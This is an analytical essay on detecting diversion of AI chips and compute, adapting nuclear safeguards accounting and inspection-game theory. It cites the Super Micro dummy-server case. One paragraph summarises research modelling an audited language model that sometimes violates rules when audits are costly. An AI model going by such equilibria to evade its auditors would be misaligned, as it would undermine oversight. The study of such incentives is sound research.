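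There is a good case for setting the accounting period and the testing period separately. Operators could close their compute accounts every week or month, while the inspector tests the cumulative figure over a year. The alarm threshold for each weekly or monthly account can be high because it is meant to catch large diversions quickly. Each alarm takes time to investigate, and in 1985 Avenhaus and colleagues noted that nuclear inspectors had no generally accepted procedure for doing so.

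All of an operator's sites should close their accounts on the same day. If one data centre closes its books on the 15th and another on the 31st, the inspector cannot simply add up their monthly balances to look for a diversion spread across both. The IAEA evaluates each part of a plant over its own accounting period, and *Detecting Nuclear Material Diversion At The State-level* (Norman and Baute, 2021) reports that attempts to combine the results into a conclusion about a whole state failed partly because the periods didn't match. AI regulators could avoid this by setting common closing dates from the start.

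## What changes when reports may be false?

An operator that writes every entry in its own account can make the account balance whatever has happened to the chips. In the earlier example, a site with a book inventory of 21,395 chips was 18 short. The operator could have hidden the shortfall by recording 1,982 new chips instead of 2,000, 118 destroyed chips instead of 100, or a false count of 21,395. In each case the account would balance, and an inspector who saw only the totals could not tell it from the account of a site with no missing chips.

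For compute, a declared total that matches the inspector's estimate too closely can be a warning. If the estimate has a standard error of 3%, and the errors are independent from month to month, an honest operator's declaration will fall within 1% of the estimate about one month in four. The chance of this happening twelve months in a row is about one in ten million. Either the inspector's estimate is more accurate than its standard error suggests, or the operator has predicted the estimate and written its declarations to match.

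The IAEA calls the entries that make such fitting easy "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". They are routine entries, such as waste, discards and corrections to earlier reports, that an operator can adjust until the account balances. Scrapped chips, chips in transit and clerical corrections could serve the same purpose in a chip account, as could crashed runs, test jobs and repeated calculations in a compute account. A single entry of this kind rarely looks odd, so the IAEA also tracks how they change over time.

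### Five figures an operator can falsify

Each kind of false report leaves something outside the operator's books that an inspector can compare it with.

| False figure | What it can hide | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts too low | Chips that arrived but never entered the books | The supplier's list of serial numbers; carrier and customs records |
| Stock on hand too high | Chips that have left | A check of randomly chosen chips, switched on |
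| Retirements too high | Working chips written off as broken or destroyed | The manufacturer's record of returns; an outside witness to the destruction |
| Wrong location | Chips at another site or in another country | A visit; a location check by signal; the site's power supply |
| Work performed too high | Computation spent on undeclared jobs | Reruns of declared jobs; power and network records; customers' bills |

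Overstating stock is harder to keep up than falsely writing off chips, because the chips are still missing at every count and the operator has to deceive the inspector each time. If an operator falsely reports that 100 chips were destroyed and the inspector believes it once, nobody expects to see those chips again. Inspectors therefore have good reason to concentrate on checking chips when they are destroyed, even though those chips are old.

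The inspector can also compare the number of chips written off as failed with a normal failure rate. At the 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so one that reported 2,000 failures would need to explain why. But that rate comes from a single fleet with only about five replacements a year, so it is too uncertain to expose a small excess. There is no normal rate for old chips that an owner chooses to scrap.

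Understated receipts are the hardest to find on a visit. If the unreported chips never entered the building, the site's accounts will match the chips in its racks, and only the supplier's or carrier's records can show the discrepancy. Checking those records works as long as the people who keep them are not part of the deception.

### The Super Micro case

In a case brought in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that some reports were false. They charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the server builder Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant.

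In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the indictment, the Justice Department alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

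The defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, to deceive the manufacturer's own compliance team. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Security cameras filmed the two men using a hair dryer to peel off serial numbers, which they then stuck onto the dummies and their boxes.

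The inspection may also have been weak. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that the indictment alleges one auditor was away at entertainment the buyer had paid for while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, citing the same indictment, adds that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

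If the allegations are true, comparing the supplier's shipments with the buyer's receipts would not have exposed the scheme. The orders and deliveries were real, so the two lists would have matched, and a senior executive of the supplier was involved. If nearly every server in the warehouse was a dummy, an inspector could have discovered this by picking one at random and switching it on, so a larger sample would have added little.

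Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His four counts are three of conspiracy and one of obstructing justice (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). The claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations, since Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). In November, Singapore's home affairs ministry said that it too was investigating possible false declarations in server purchases (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

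### Measuring a sample again

Nuclear inspectors have long assumed that a plant's figures may be false. They pick some of the items on the operator's list at random, measure them again, and compare the results with the reported values. The IAEA calls the difference, scaled up from the sample to the whole entry, the D statistic. With N items on the list and n in the sample, this is

D = (N/n) × the sum of (reported value − measured value) over the sampled items

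Suppose a site's books show 10,000 chips and the operator reports a count of 10,000, so MUF is zero. The inspector picks 500 serial numbers, switches on the chips, and finds that five are dummies. The operator's count therefore probably overstates the whole stock by about 5 × 10,000/500 = 100 chips.

The inspector then recalculates the balance with the measured values in place of the reported ones. The IAEA calls the result the inspector's estimate of MUF, or MUF − D. In this calculation, D for each entry takes the sign that the entry has in the balance. The balance subtracts the physical inventory from the book inventory, so an overstatement of 100 chips counts as −100, and

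MUF − D = 0 − (−100) = 100

The account balanced perfectly, but the stock is an estimated 100 chips short. Five dummies in a sample of 500 are consistent with about 30 to 230 in the whole stock. For chips, this uncertainty hardly matters at first, because one dummy is reason enough to investigate. The estimate is more useful for deciding how large the investigation should be.

### Hiding a diversion in the gap or in the books

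The agency distinguishes two ways to conceal a diversion. In a "diversion into MUF", the operator takes the material and keeps truthful books, hoping the gap will pass for measurement error. In a "diversion into D", the operator takes the material but leaves the old figures in the books. This leaves no gap, but an inspector who measures the right items can prove the books are false.

An operator's choice between diversion into MUF and falsification depends on how accurate the balance is. Chips can be counted with practically no error, so a diversion into MUF would be obvious and a thief has to falsify something. Compute is measured less accurately, and the inspector in the earlier example had only a 9% chance of noticing a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator satisfied with a run of that size need not falsify anything.

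An operator with larger ambitions can combine the two methods. Take the same data centre, which does about 104 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, with a standard error of 3.1 × 10²⁴. The operator diverts 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It declares 400 jobs of equal size and may exaggerate all of them by the same percentage. The inspector reruns 25 jobs chosen at random and measures each with an independent error of 10%. The error in the average is 10% divided by √25, or 2%, which makes the standard error of D about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two errors are independent, so the standard error of MUF − D is

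√(3.1² + 2.1²) × 10²⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The numbers in the table are invented, and the errors follow a bell curve. MUF and D are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each of the last three columns gives the detection probability of a different test, and each test has a total false-alarm probability of about 5%.

| What the operator does | MUF | D | Test MUF only | Test MUF and D separately | Test MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
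| Declares only the real work | 12 | 0 | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Exaggerates enough to cover everything | 0 | −12 | 5% | nearly 100% | 94% |
| Exaggerates enough to cover a third | 8 | −4 | 82% | 86% | 94% |

An inspector who tests only the balance (MUF) cannot catch an operator that falsifies its books completely. Testing MUF and D separately fixes this, but the operator can then split the diversion between them so that neither figure looks very large. Testing MUF − D recombines the two parts, so the operator gains nothing by splitting them. However, this test is slightly less likely to catch an operator that keeps truthful books.

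Applying the method to compute instead of plutonium requires a further assumption. A nuclear inspector weighs a container that is still there, but rerunning a job shows only how much computation it takes, not that the operator's chips did it last month. An operator could declare a valid job that it never ran, or one that it ran a year ago. The inspector would also need evidence from the time of the run, such as the signed certificates or network records described earlier. As with lists of chips, the operator must also commit to its list of jobs first.

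The example also assumes that the operator exaggerates every job a little. If the operator instead invented 46 whole jobs and reported the others truthfully, an inspector who checked 25 of the 400 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one invented job. The inspector would not need a precise measurement to see that something was wrong with it.

The IAEA calls an item a gross defect if all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect if some fraction is still there, and a bias defect if only a small fraction is missing. The smaller each defect is, the more of them an operator needs to remove the same total. Suppose 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight, and 1,000 chips are missing. If the operator replaced 125 whole servers with dummies, the inspector would have to examine about 300 servers for a 95% chance of finding one, but each check would be quick.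 If the operator took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, checking 38 servers would be enough, but the inspector would have to open each one and count the chips. Since inspectors don't know in advance which method an operator used, the IAEA divides its sample between quick checks on many items and precise measurements on a few.

### When the inspector fails to recognise a fake

The usual sampling formula assumes that an inspector who checks a false item will see that it is false. The IAEA states this assumption and divides detection into two steps, both of which must succeed. The selection probability is the chance that the sample includes a defective item, and the identification probability is the chance that the measurement reveals the defect.

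Let q be the chance that a check recognises a false item. If the inspector checks n of N chips, any one false chip is in the sample with probability n/N and is then recognised with probability q. It escapes with probability 1 − qn/N. If d chips are false and the checks succeed or fail independently, all of them escape with a probability of approximately

(1 − qn/N)^d

Setting this equal to the accepted risk b and solving for n gives

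n ≈ (N/q) × (1 − b^(1/d))

This is the earlier formula divided by q. An inspector who recognises half the fakes has to check twice as many chips. For a list of 100,000 chips and a 5% risk of missing the diversion, the numbers are:

| Chance of recognising a fake | 1,000 false chips | 100 false chips | 10 false chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,950 | 25,900 |
| 90% | 332 | 3,280 | 28,800 |
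| 50% | 598 | 5,900 | 51,800 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 14,800 | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because even a check of every chip would miss all ten fakes 11% of the time.

The formula also gives a rule for choosing between checks. If an inspector recognises 20% of fakes by reading labels and practically all of them by switching the chips on, switching them on is the better use of time provided it takes less than five times as long.

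That rule still overstates how well label checks work, because their failures are unlikely to be independent. An operator that orders a thousand replicas will probably get them all from one workshop, so if one label fools the inspector, the others will too. If there is a 50% chance that the labels are that good, no number of label checks can raise the detection probability above 50%, although the table gives 95% for 598 checks. Switching on about 300 randomly chosen chips would do far better. If the inspector is absent, as the auditor allegedly was in the Super Micro case, q is zero for the whole visit.

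### Checks that are harder to fool

The most direct way to detect a dummy chip is to switch it on and have it use its cryptographic key to answer a challenge, which a replica with a copied label could not do. This takes time, and chips in storage need a server, power and cooling before they can respond. The check works only if the key has stayed secret and the response comes from the chip in front of the inspector, not from one elsewhere on the network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also recommends simpler precautions, such as looking for signs that someone has moved a label and comparing the credentials of the people who meet the inspectors with a list the company sent beforehand.

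In a random return request, the regulator picks chips by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them in. The inspector then does not have to visit a building that the operator has prepared. Staff can test the chips on their own equipment at an office the regulator controls, so q should be high. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and requiring owners to use an established courier, so that it is harder to send a chip secretly from somewhere else.

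The paper argues that this would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make. That depends on how the regulator draws the sample. An operator with 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year at the failure rate the paper cites. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of that operator's chips are gone, the regulator would have to ask for about 300, which would add two thirds to the operator's yearly swaps. To notice that 100 chips are gone, it would have to ask for 2,950. But to check whether 1% of a million exported chips are missing, the regulator could spread the same 300 requests over many owners, who together replace about 4,500 chips a year. The method is therefore better suited to checking a whole country's imports than a single company's stock. A day or two may also be long enough to bring a chip back from a neighbouring country.

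Checking a chip's location by signal delay does not require moving the chip. An operator cannot fake a nearby location by slowing the reply, because a slower reply only makes the chip look as if it could be farther away. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, developers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

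Many replies, however, will be too slow to establish which country the chips are in. The 10-millisecond reply in the earlier example leaves a radius of 1,500 kilometres, and Kunming in southern China is only about 1,270 kilometres from Bangkok. To rule out Kunming, a server in Bangkok would need a reply within about 8.5 milliseconds. The inspector could draw a smaller circle by assuming that signals travel at the speed of ordinary networks, but an operator with an unusually fast connection could then make its chips appear closer than they are. Placing more servers near sensitive borders is safer. The servers also need protection, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

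Proof of identity does not stop an operator from showing the same genuine chip at two sites, which the IAEA calls "borrowing". Visiting the sites at the same time, the remedy described earlier, needs many inspectors. At Shavit's rate of about four checks per inspector per day, 100 inspectors would need more than a week to do even 30 checks at each of 100 sites, though they could work faster if they only had to confirm identities. An operator could also borrow from a site that is not on the list, and the inspector would then have to rely on the serial numbers and keys.

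At plants that make nuclear fuel, the agency sometimes replaces simultaneous inspections with random visits at short notice. The operator deposits its figures in a "mailbox" almost as they arise, without knowing when an inspector will come. Whatever the inspector finds must match the figures already deposited. Chip operators could similarly deposit an updated rack map every day. They could not then revise the map after hearing of a visit, but some could still move chips during the notice period. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which would be plenty of time to move chips to another data centre by lorry.

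Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal on a container or door shows whether anyone has opened it, and some electronic seals record each opening. Inspectors who find a seal intact can rely on their previous check instead of repeating it. But if they mistook dummy chips for real ones during that check, the seal won't reveal the mistake.

Seals would suit chips in storage better than chips in use. At the failure rate above, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one chip a day, and each replacement would break a seal, as would repairs to fans and cables. When a seal is broken, the IAEA checks the material again rather than treating the break as proof of theft. A busy data centre might have so many broken seals that using them would save the inspector little work.

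Cameras would leave technicians free to work and could record who removed which server. But they miss whatever happens outside their view, and someone has to review the footage. An operator might also send the inspector false footage, which is easier now that software can generate convincing video in real time. The export paper's countermeasures include giving each camera its own cryptographic identity and placing it in view of another. The paper also mentions a nuclear inspection system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so that a forger would have to deceive two kinds of sensor.

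The paper proposes using these methods in layers. Signal checks would run all the time, and an anomaly would lead to a video inspection or a visit. This saves money, but an operator who learns to fool the signal checks would give inspectors no reason to come. Inspectors should therefore also visit some sites chosen at random, including those with perfect records.

Comparing a buyer's chip purchases with its power supply requires no site access, and it might have raised questions early in the Super Micro case. The Justice Department calls the buyer only "Company-1", but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing a Bloomberg report, identifies it as OBON, a company in Bangkok. According to unnamed officials, OBON did not have the roughly 100 megawatts of data centre capacity that its purchases required, and Thailand as a whole had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data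 centres operating.

A rough calculation supports the figure. At $30,000 a chip, $2.5 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the total is about 100 megawatts. The price and power figures are assumptions, and complete servers cost more per chip, but even half that total would be hard to overlook in a country of Thailand's size.

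The comparison is too coarse to reveal a small diversion. A 5% error in a 100-megawatt site's power use corresponds to about 4,000 chips, and a site with ample power may hold fewer chips than it could run. Nvidia also disputes that a shortage of power is suspicious, because a young company may buy servers first and use them to raise money for the building. Such a company would still have the servers in storage, and an inspector could ask to see them and switch a few on.

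## How should inspections be used when they are costly?

An inspector who cannot visit every site should choose visits at least partly at random, and make them often enough that an operator expects to lose by cheating. The required frequency depends on what the operator would gain from a violation, what it would lose if caught, and how reliably a visit uncovers a violation. Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector decides when to inspect and an operator decides whether and when to break the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the operator to obey the rules, so a scheme that catches many violators falls short of that ideal.

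Research on inspection games grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Applying the results to AI chips assumes that chip operators weigh gains against losses in the same calculating way. The payoffs in the examples are invented.

### How often to visit

Suppose an operator gains G from a violation that nobody detects and loses L if the inspector detects it. If the detection probability is p, the operator's expected gain from violating is

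(1 − p)G − pL

Complying gains it nothing, so it complies if this expression is zero or less, which means

p ≥ G/(G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 3, the detection probability must be at least 25%. If a visit finds an existing violation 80% of the time, the inspector has to visit with a probability of 0.25/0.8, or about 31%, in each accounting period. At exactly that rate, the operator is indifferent between complying and violating, so the inspector should visit slightly more often.

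Because this is a threshold, spreading a small budget evenly can deter nobody. Suppose there are 100 such operators and the inspector can afford 20 visits per period. If every operator faces a 20% chance of a visit, the detection probability is 16%, and they all still expect to gain by cheating. If they all cheat, the visits catch about 16 of them. If the inspector draws the 20 sites from a group of 60, each operator in that group faces a 33% chance of a visit and complies. The other 40 are not deterred, so the group should contain the sites where a violation would do the most harm.

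Real operators differ, and their response to more visits would be more gradual than this. Deterring an operator that stands to gain 3 from cheating and lose 3 if caught takes a visit in 63% of periods, while deterring one that stands to gain 0.5 and lose the same 3 takes a visit in 18%. A single rate between these would be too low to deter the first operator and would waste visits on the second.

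### When the inspector counts the cost

So far the inspector has followed a fixed rule. Now suppose the inspector decides each period whether to visit. A visit costs c, and detecting a violation is worth V more to the inspector than missing it. If the operator violates with probability q, the expected benefit of a visit is 0.8qV, so the inspector visits only if 0.8qV is greater than c.

No predictable pattern can last. If operators always complied, the inspector would save money by staying at home, and then operators would start to cheat. If they always cheated, the inspector would always visit, and they would stop. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random and neither can gain by changing its own probabilities. The inspector is willing to randomise only if a visit exactly pays for itself, so

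0.8qV = c, which gives q = c/(0.8V)

Similarly, the operator is willing to randomise only if the visiting rate is G/(0.8(G + L)), the 31% calculated above. If a visit costs $100,000 and a detection is worth $5 million, operators violate 2.5% of the time.

In this model, the violation rate q does not depend on the penalty L. If L rises from 3 to 9, the visiting rate falls from 31% to 12.5%, but operators still violate 2.5% of the time. A harsher penalty at first makes operators more cautious, so visits find fewer violations, and the inspector cuts back on visits until cheating is as attractive as it was before. The public saves money on visits, but compliance does not improve. Halving the cost of a visit, c, does halve q.

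Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same effect in a model for training language models, where one program answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. A harsher penalty deters offences if the chance of an audit is fixed, but it also weakens the reason to audit if the auditor can respond. They also find that players who adjust gradually do not generally settle at the mixed equilibrium. Chip inspectors and operators might likewise swing between lax periods and crackdowns.

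### Announcing the rate in advance

The inspector can avoid this result by announcing a visiting rate and keeping to it. At a rate of 32%, the detection probability is 25.6%, and an operator would expect a small loss from violating, so it complies. With this commitment, a larger penalty helps because it lets the inspector announce a lower rate without causing violations.

Commitment can save a lot. Suppose that an undetected violation does $5 million of harm and that detection prevents all of it. Without commitment, the inspector does no better on average than if it never visited, and the expected cost is 2.5% of $5 million, or $125,000 per operator per period. With commitment, the only cost is that of visiting 32% of the time at $100,000 per visit, or $32,000.

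The inspector has to keep visiting sites even though it expects to find them in order. When the visits turn up nothing year after year, a finance ministry may conclude that they are unnecessary and cut their budget. If operators see the budget shrinking, the inspector's announcement that it will inspect no longer deters them.

An inspector can still make such a promise more easily than an operator can. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out that an operator planning to break the rules can hardly announce its strategy. The paper also describes how the IAEA comes close to commitment. States agree on how often the agency will inspect and fund it accordingly, so it does not have to justify each visit by what it expects to find. An AI regulator could go further by using a sealed random number to select sites and publishing the number afterwards, so outsiders could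 confirm that it had visited the selected sites.

### A fixed number of visits

Budgets often pay for a fixed number of visits a year, and an operator can count them. In 1962 Melvin Dresher analysed a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to inspect. The operator violates at most once and sees each visit as it happens. During a visit, the inspector always detects a violation committed in that period but cannot detect earlier ones. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of this game.

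The smallest interesting case has two periods and one visit. Take G = 1 and L = 3 again, and start from the end. If the inspector has not used the visit in the first period, it will certainly come in the second, so the operator complies then. If the visit has already happened, the operator can violate in the second period without risk. The only real decisions are therefore in the first period, where the operator's payoffs are:

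| | Operator waits | Operator violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in the first period | 1 | −3 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period. An operator that waits expects to gain x. One that violates at once expects (1 − x) − 3x, or 1 − 4x. The inspector wants the better of these two options to be as poor as possible, and that happens when they are equal:

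x = 1 − 4x, so x = 1/5

The inspector should visit in the first period with 20% probability and otherwise wait for the second. The operator then expects to gain 0.2 whether it acts in the first period or waits for the second. If the inspector chose the period by tossing a coin, the operator would wait and expect to gain 0.5.

Dresher assumed that whatever one side gains, the other loses. If y is the probability that the operator violates in the first period, the inspector expects to lose 1 − 4y by visiting in that period and y by saving the visit for the second. The two losses are equal when y is also 1/5. Overall, the operator violates in the first period 20% of the time and in the second 16% of the time, and the inspector catches the operator 4% of the time. If the penalty only equals the gain, as Dresher assumed, then x, y and the operator's expected gain are all 1/3.

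In 1966 Michael Maschler changed the game in two ways. He assumed that a detected violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means that deterrence has failed, and he let the inspector commit to a visiting probability. Suppose that a detected violation costs the inspector half as much as an undetected one. The inspector still visits in the first period with 20% probability, since that figure depends only on the operator's payoffs. The operator's behaviour depends on whether the inspector has committed:

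| | Violation in the first period | Violation in the second period | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 67% | 7% | 0.67 |
| With commitment | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

If the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, it announces a probability just above 20% of visiting in the first period, and the operator waits. The operator violates in the second period only if the visit has already been used. Von Stengel shows that with any number of periods, the operator likewise complies while visits remain and violates once they run out.

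For n periods and m visits, with b = L/G, von Stengel's formula gives the chance that the visits run out early enough for the operator to violate safely:

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i periods out of n. For twelve monthly periods and b = 3, the results are:

| Visits a year | Chance of a safe violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
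| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 2% |

A fixed quota is therefore a poor way to use the money. The inspector could instead make a separate random draw every month, with a 25% chance of a visit. This also averages three visits a year, but the operator can never rule out a visit in any month, and an operator with these payoffs has nothing to gain from violating at any time. The drawback is that the number of visits varies. A single site would get none in about 3% of years and more than six in about 1%. An agency with 100 sites could handle this variation easily, since it would make about 25 visits a month and rarely more than 35. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency in this way, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number of inspections.

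A quota also works better if the operator cannot tell when the inspector has used it. Suppose the single visit in the two-period game were instead a remote check that the operator did not notice. If the inspector were equally likely to check in either period, a violation in either one would face a 50% risk of detection, and the operator would expect to lose 1 by attempting it. Some checks on chips, such as a review of records the inspector already holds, could go unnoticed, but a visit to a data centre could not.

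In Dresher's game, the operator violates only once, but training a forbidden model might take several diversions, with most of the benefit coming from the last. Von Stengel's version allows for several violations. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the final theft completes a bomb. The inspector would not know how many violations had already succeeded, but would not need to, because the best visiting plan depends only on how many periods and visits are left. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the operator would have gained from it. With a flat fine, the best plan would depend on how close the operator was to finishing.

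### When the operator plays for time

In Dresher's game, an undetected violation succeeds at once. An operator that secretly rents out diverted chips would earn more the longer the violation continued. Avenhaus and Krieger call this "playing for time". In their basic model, a thorough inventory at the end of the year uncovers every violation, and visits during the year only uncover violations sooner. The operator complies if the penalty is larger than its gain per unit of time multiplied by the expected time to detection.

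In one worked case, the inspector makes one extra visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If visits never miss a violation, the inspector should choose these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The expected delay before detection is then at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whenever the operator starts cheating. The operator complies if the penalty outweighs what it would gain from five and a half months of cheating.

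Random timing adds little here. An inspector who always came at mid-year would allow a delay of at most six months. Surprise matters much more when an operator can undo a violation before a visit, or can act safely once the visit is over. In a later model by Avenhaus and Canty, where visits can come at any moment and both sides can revise their plans during the year, the best visiting dates are not random.

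An operator that wants to train one forbidden model does not fit this pattern, because detection is too late once the model is finished. Avenhaus and Krieger treat such cases as "critical time" games, where the inspector wins only by detecting the violation before a deadline. An inspector of AI chips would probably have to plan for both kinds of case.

The same book shows how to divide effort between the number of visits and the thoroughness of each. In an example with 100 seals at a nuclear site, the inspector wants an expected delay of no more than six months:

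| Visits during the year | Seals to check per visit | Seals to check in total | Time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

One long visit is the cheapest option because it needs the fewest checks and the least travel. Two or three visits would make sense only if there were practical limits, for example if inspectors could not check 84 seals in a day. The result depends on the detection target. To detect a violation within a few weeks, the inspector would have to visit more often.

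### Visits that depend on the report

None of these models uses the operator's reports. An inspector who has those reports will want to visit the sites whose accounts look wrong, and economists have studied when this is a good policy.

In 1979 Robert Townsend analysed a lender who can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit, a problem known as costly state verification. In Townsend's solution, the lender audits only borrowers who report that they cannot pay a fixed sum. The lender does not need to audit those who pay in full, because they have gained nothing by lying. Later economists, including Kim Border and Joel Sobel in 1987 and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, let the auditor choose at random which reports to check. This usually keeps people honest at a lower cost than auditing every low report.

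Operators benefit from reporting that chips broke, that they stood idle or that software ran inefficiently, so an inspector should check such claims more often than others, much as a lender checks a borrower who claims to be too poor to repay. But a lender can skip the check when the borrower pays in full, whereas a chip report that balances perfectly may still be false.

If inspectors visit only suspicious sites, an operator that can write a plausible report faces no risk at all. To see how many other visits are necessary, suppose that 10% of honest reports contain an anomaly, such as a late entry or a total that does not add up. The inspector visits every site with an anomaly and a random share r of the others. If a violator's report contains an anomaly with probability a, its chance of a visit is

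a + (1 − a)r

With the earlier payoffs, this must be at least 31.25%. The table shows the random share this requires and how often inspectors would then visit an honest operator.

| Violators whose reports contain an anomaly | Random visits to sites with clean reports | Average visits to an honest site, per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 24% | 0.31 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.23 |
| 30% | 2% | 0.12 |

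An inspector who ignored the reports and visited every site at the same rate would need 0.31 visits per period. Using the reports saves money only if violators produce anomalies more often than honest operators do. If violators produce them less often, the inspector spends more than under a purely random policy, and the extra visits all go to honest operators who made mistakes.

The inspector will not know which row applies. An early estimate may also go out of date, because operators can learn which entries prompt a visit and avoid them. The safest policy is therefore to set the random minimum at about 31%, which is high enough to deter an operator whose false reports look perfect, and to pay for additional visits after anomalies. A lower minimum relies on operators continuing to make mistakes in their false reports.

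Visits after anomalies are still useful when the minimum rate of random visits is high enough to deter violations, because they force an operator that wants to hide a violation to falsify its records. If inspectors ignored anomalies, the operator could keep truthful records and avoid that expense. If forging records and building dummy servers costs the operator 0.4, the detection probability needed for deterrence falls from 25% to (1 − 0.4)/4, or 15%, and the required rate of random visits falls from 31% to 19%.

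*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers on-site inspections too costly for routine use and would mostly reserve them for high-risk exports and anomalies. Cheaper methods, such as random return requests, could then provide the minimum level of random checking.

A remote check that finds a violation only 20% of the time cannot reach the 25% threshold, however little it costs and even if the inspector repeats it in every period. It can help deter violations only when combined with a stronger measure.

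### Who inspects, and who pays

Government inspectors can demand access and refer a case directly for prosecution, but the US export control agency is already short of staff. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore proposes that exporters or accredited private auditors do much of the work, though no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

Private auditors would make it easier to carry out many visits, but an auditor that the operator selects and pays may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. An operator might also prefer an auditor with a reputation for finding nothing. A regulator could reduce both risks by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all operators.

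The levy should not depend on whether inspectors visit a site, or honest operators would pay for being randomly selected. Reserving the money for inspections would also help with the commitment problem, because the inspector would have little reason to skip them even when it expects to find nothing.

The deterrence threshold also applies to auditors. Suppose an operator offers an auditor $100,000 to overlook missing chips, and the auditor would lose accreditation worth $900,000 if caught. If a second team repeats 10% of audits at random and always exposes a false one, the bribe is no longer worth taking. Agarwal and colleagues report that economists have also proposed paying enforcers enough to make collusion irrational.

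In an agreement between states, neither government is likely to trust auditors accredited by the other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares who carried out inspections in past arms control, using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

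In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. In treaties among many states, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases, about ten times the share in treaties between two states.

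Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a government cannot so easily dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. The figures support this less strongly than the researchers suggest, because even among treaties with many members, more than half of the mechanisms did not rely on institutional inspectors. The comparison also came out of a two-day research event, and it covers what negotiators chose without measuring which arrangements detected or deterred violations.

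Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. An institution can spread the cost of cameras, seals and data links over many sites and years. Only two-party treaties protected states' own surveillance, such as satellites, from interference (ten clauses) or banned concealment (seven clauses). Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that an AI treaty with more than two parties also leave such surveillance unobstructed, which would be new for a treaty of that kind.

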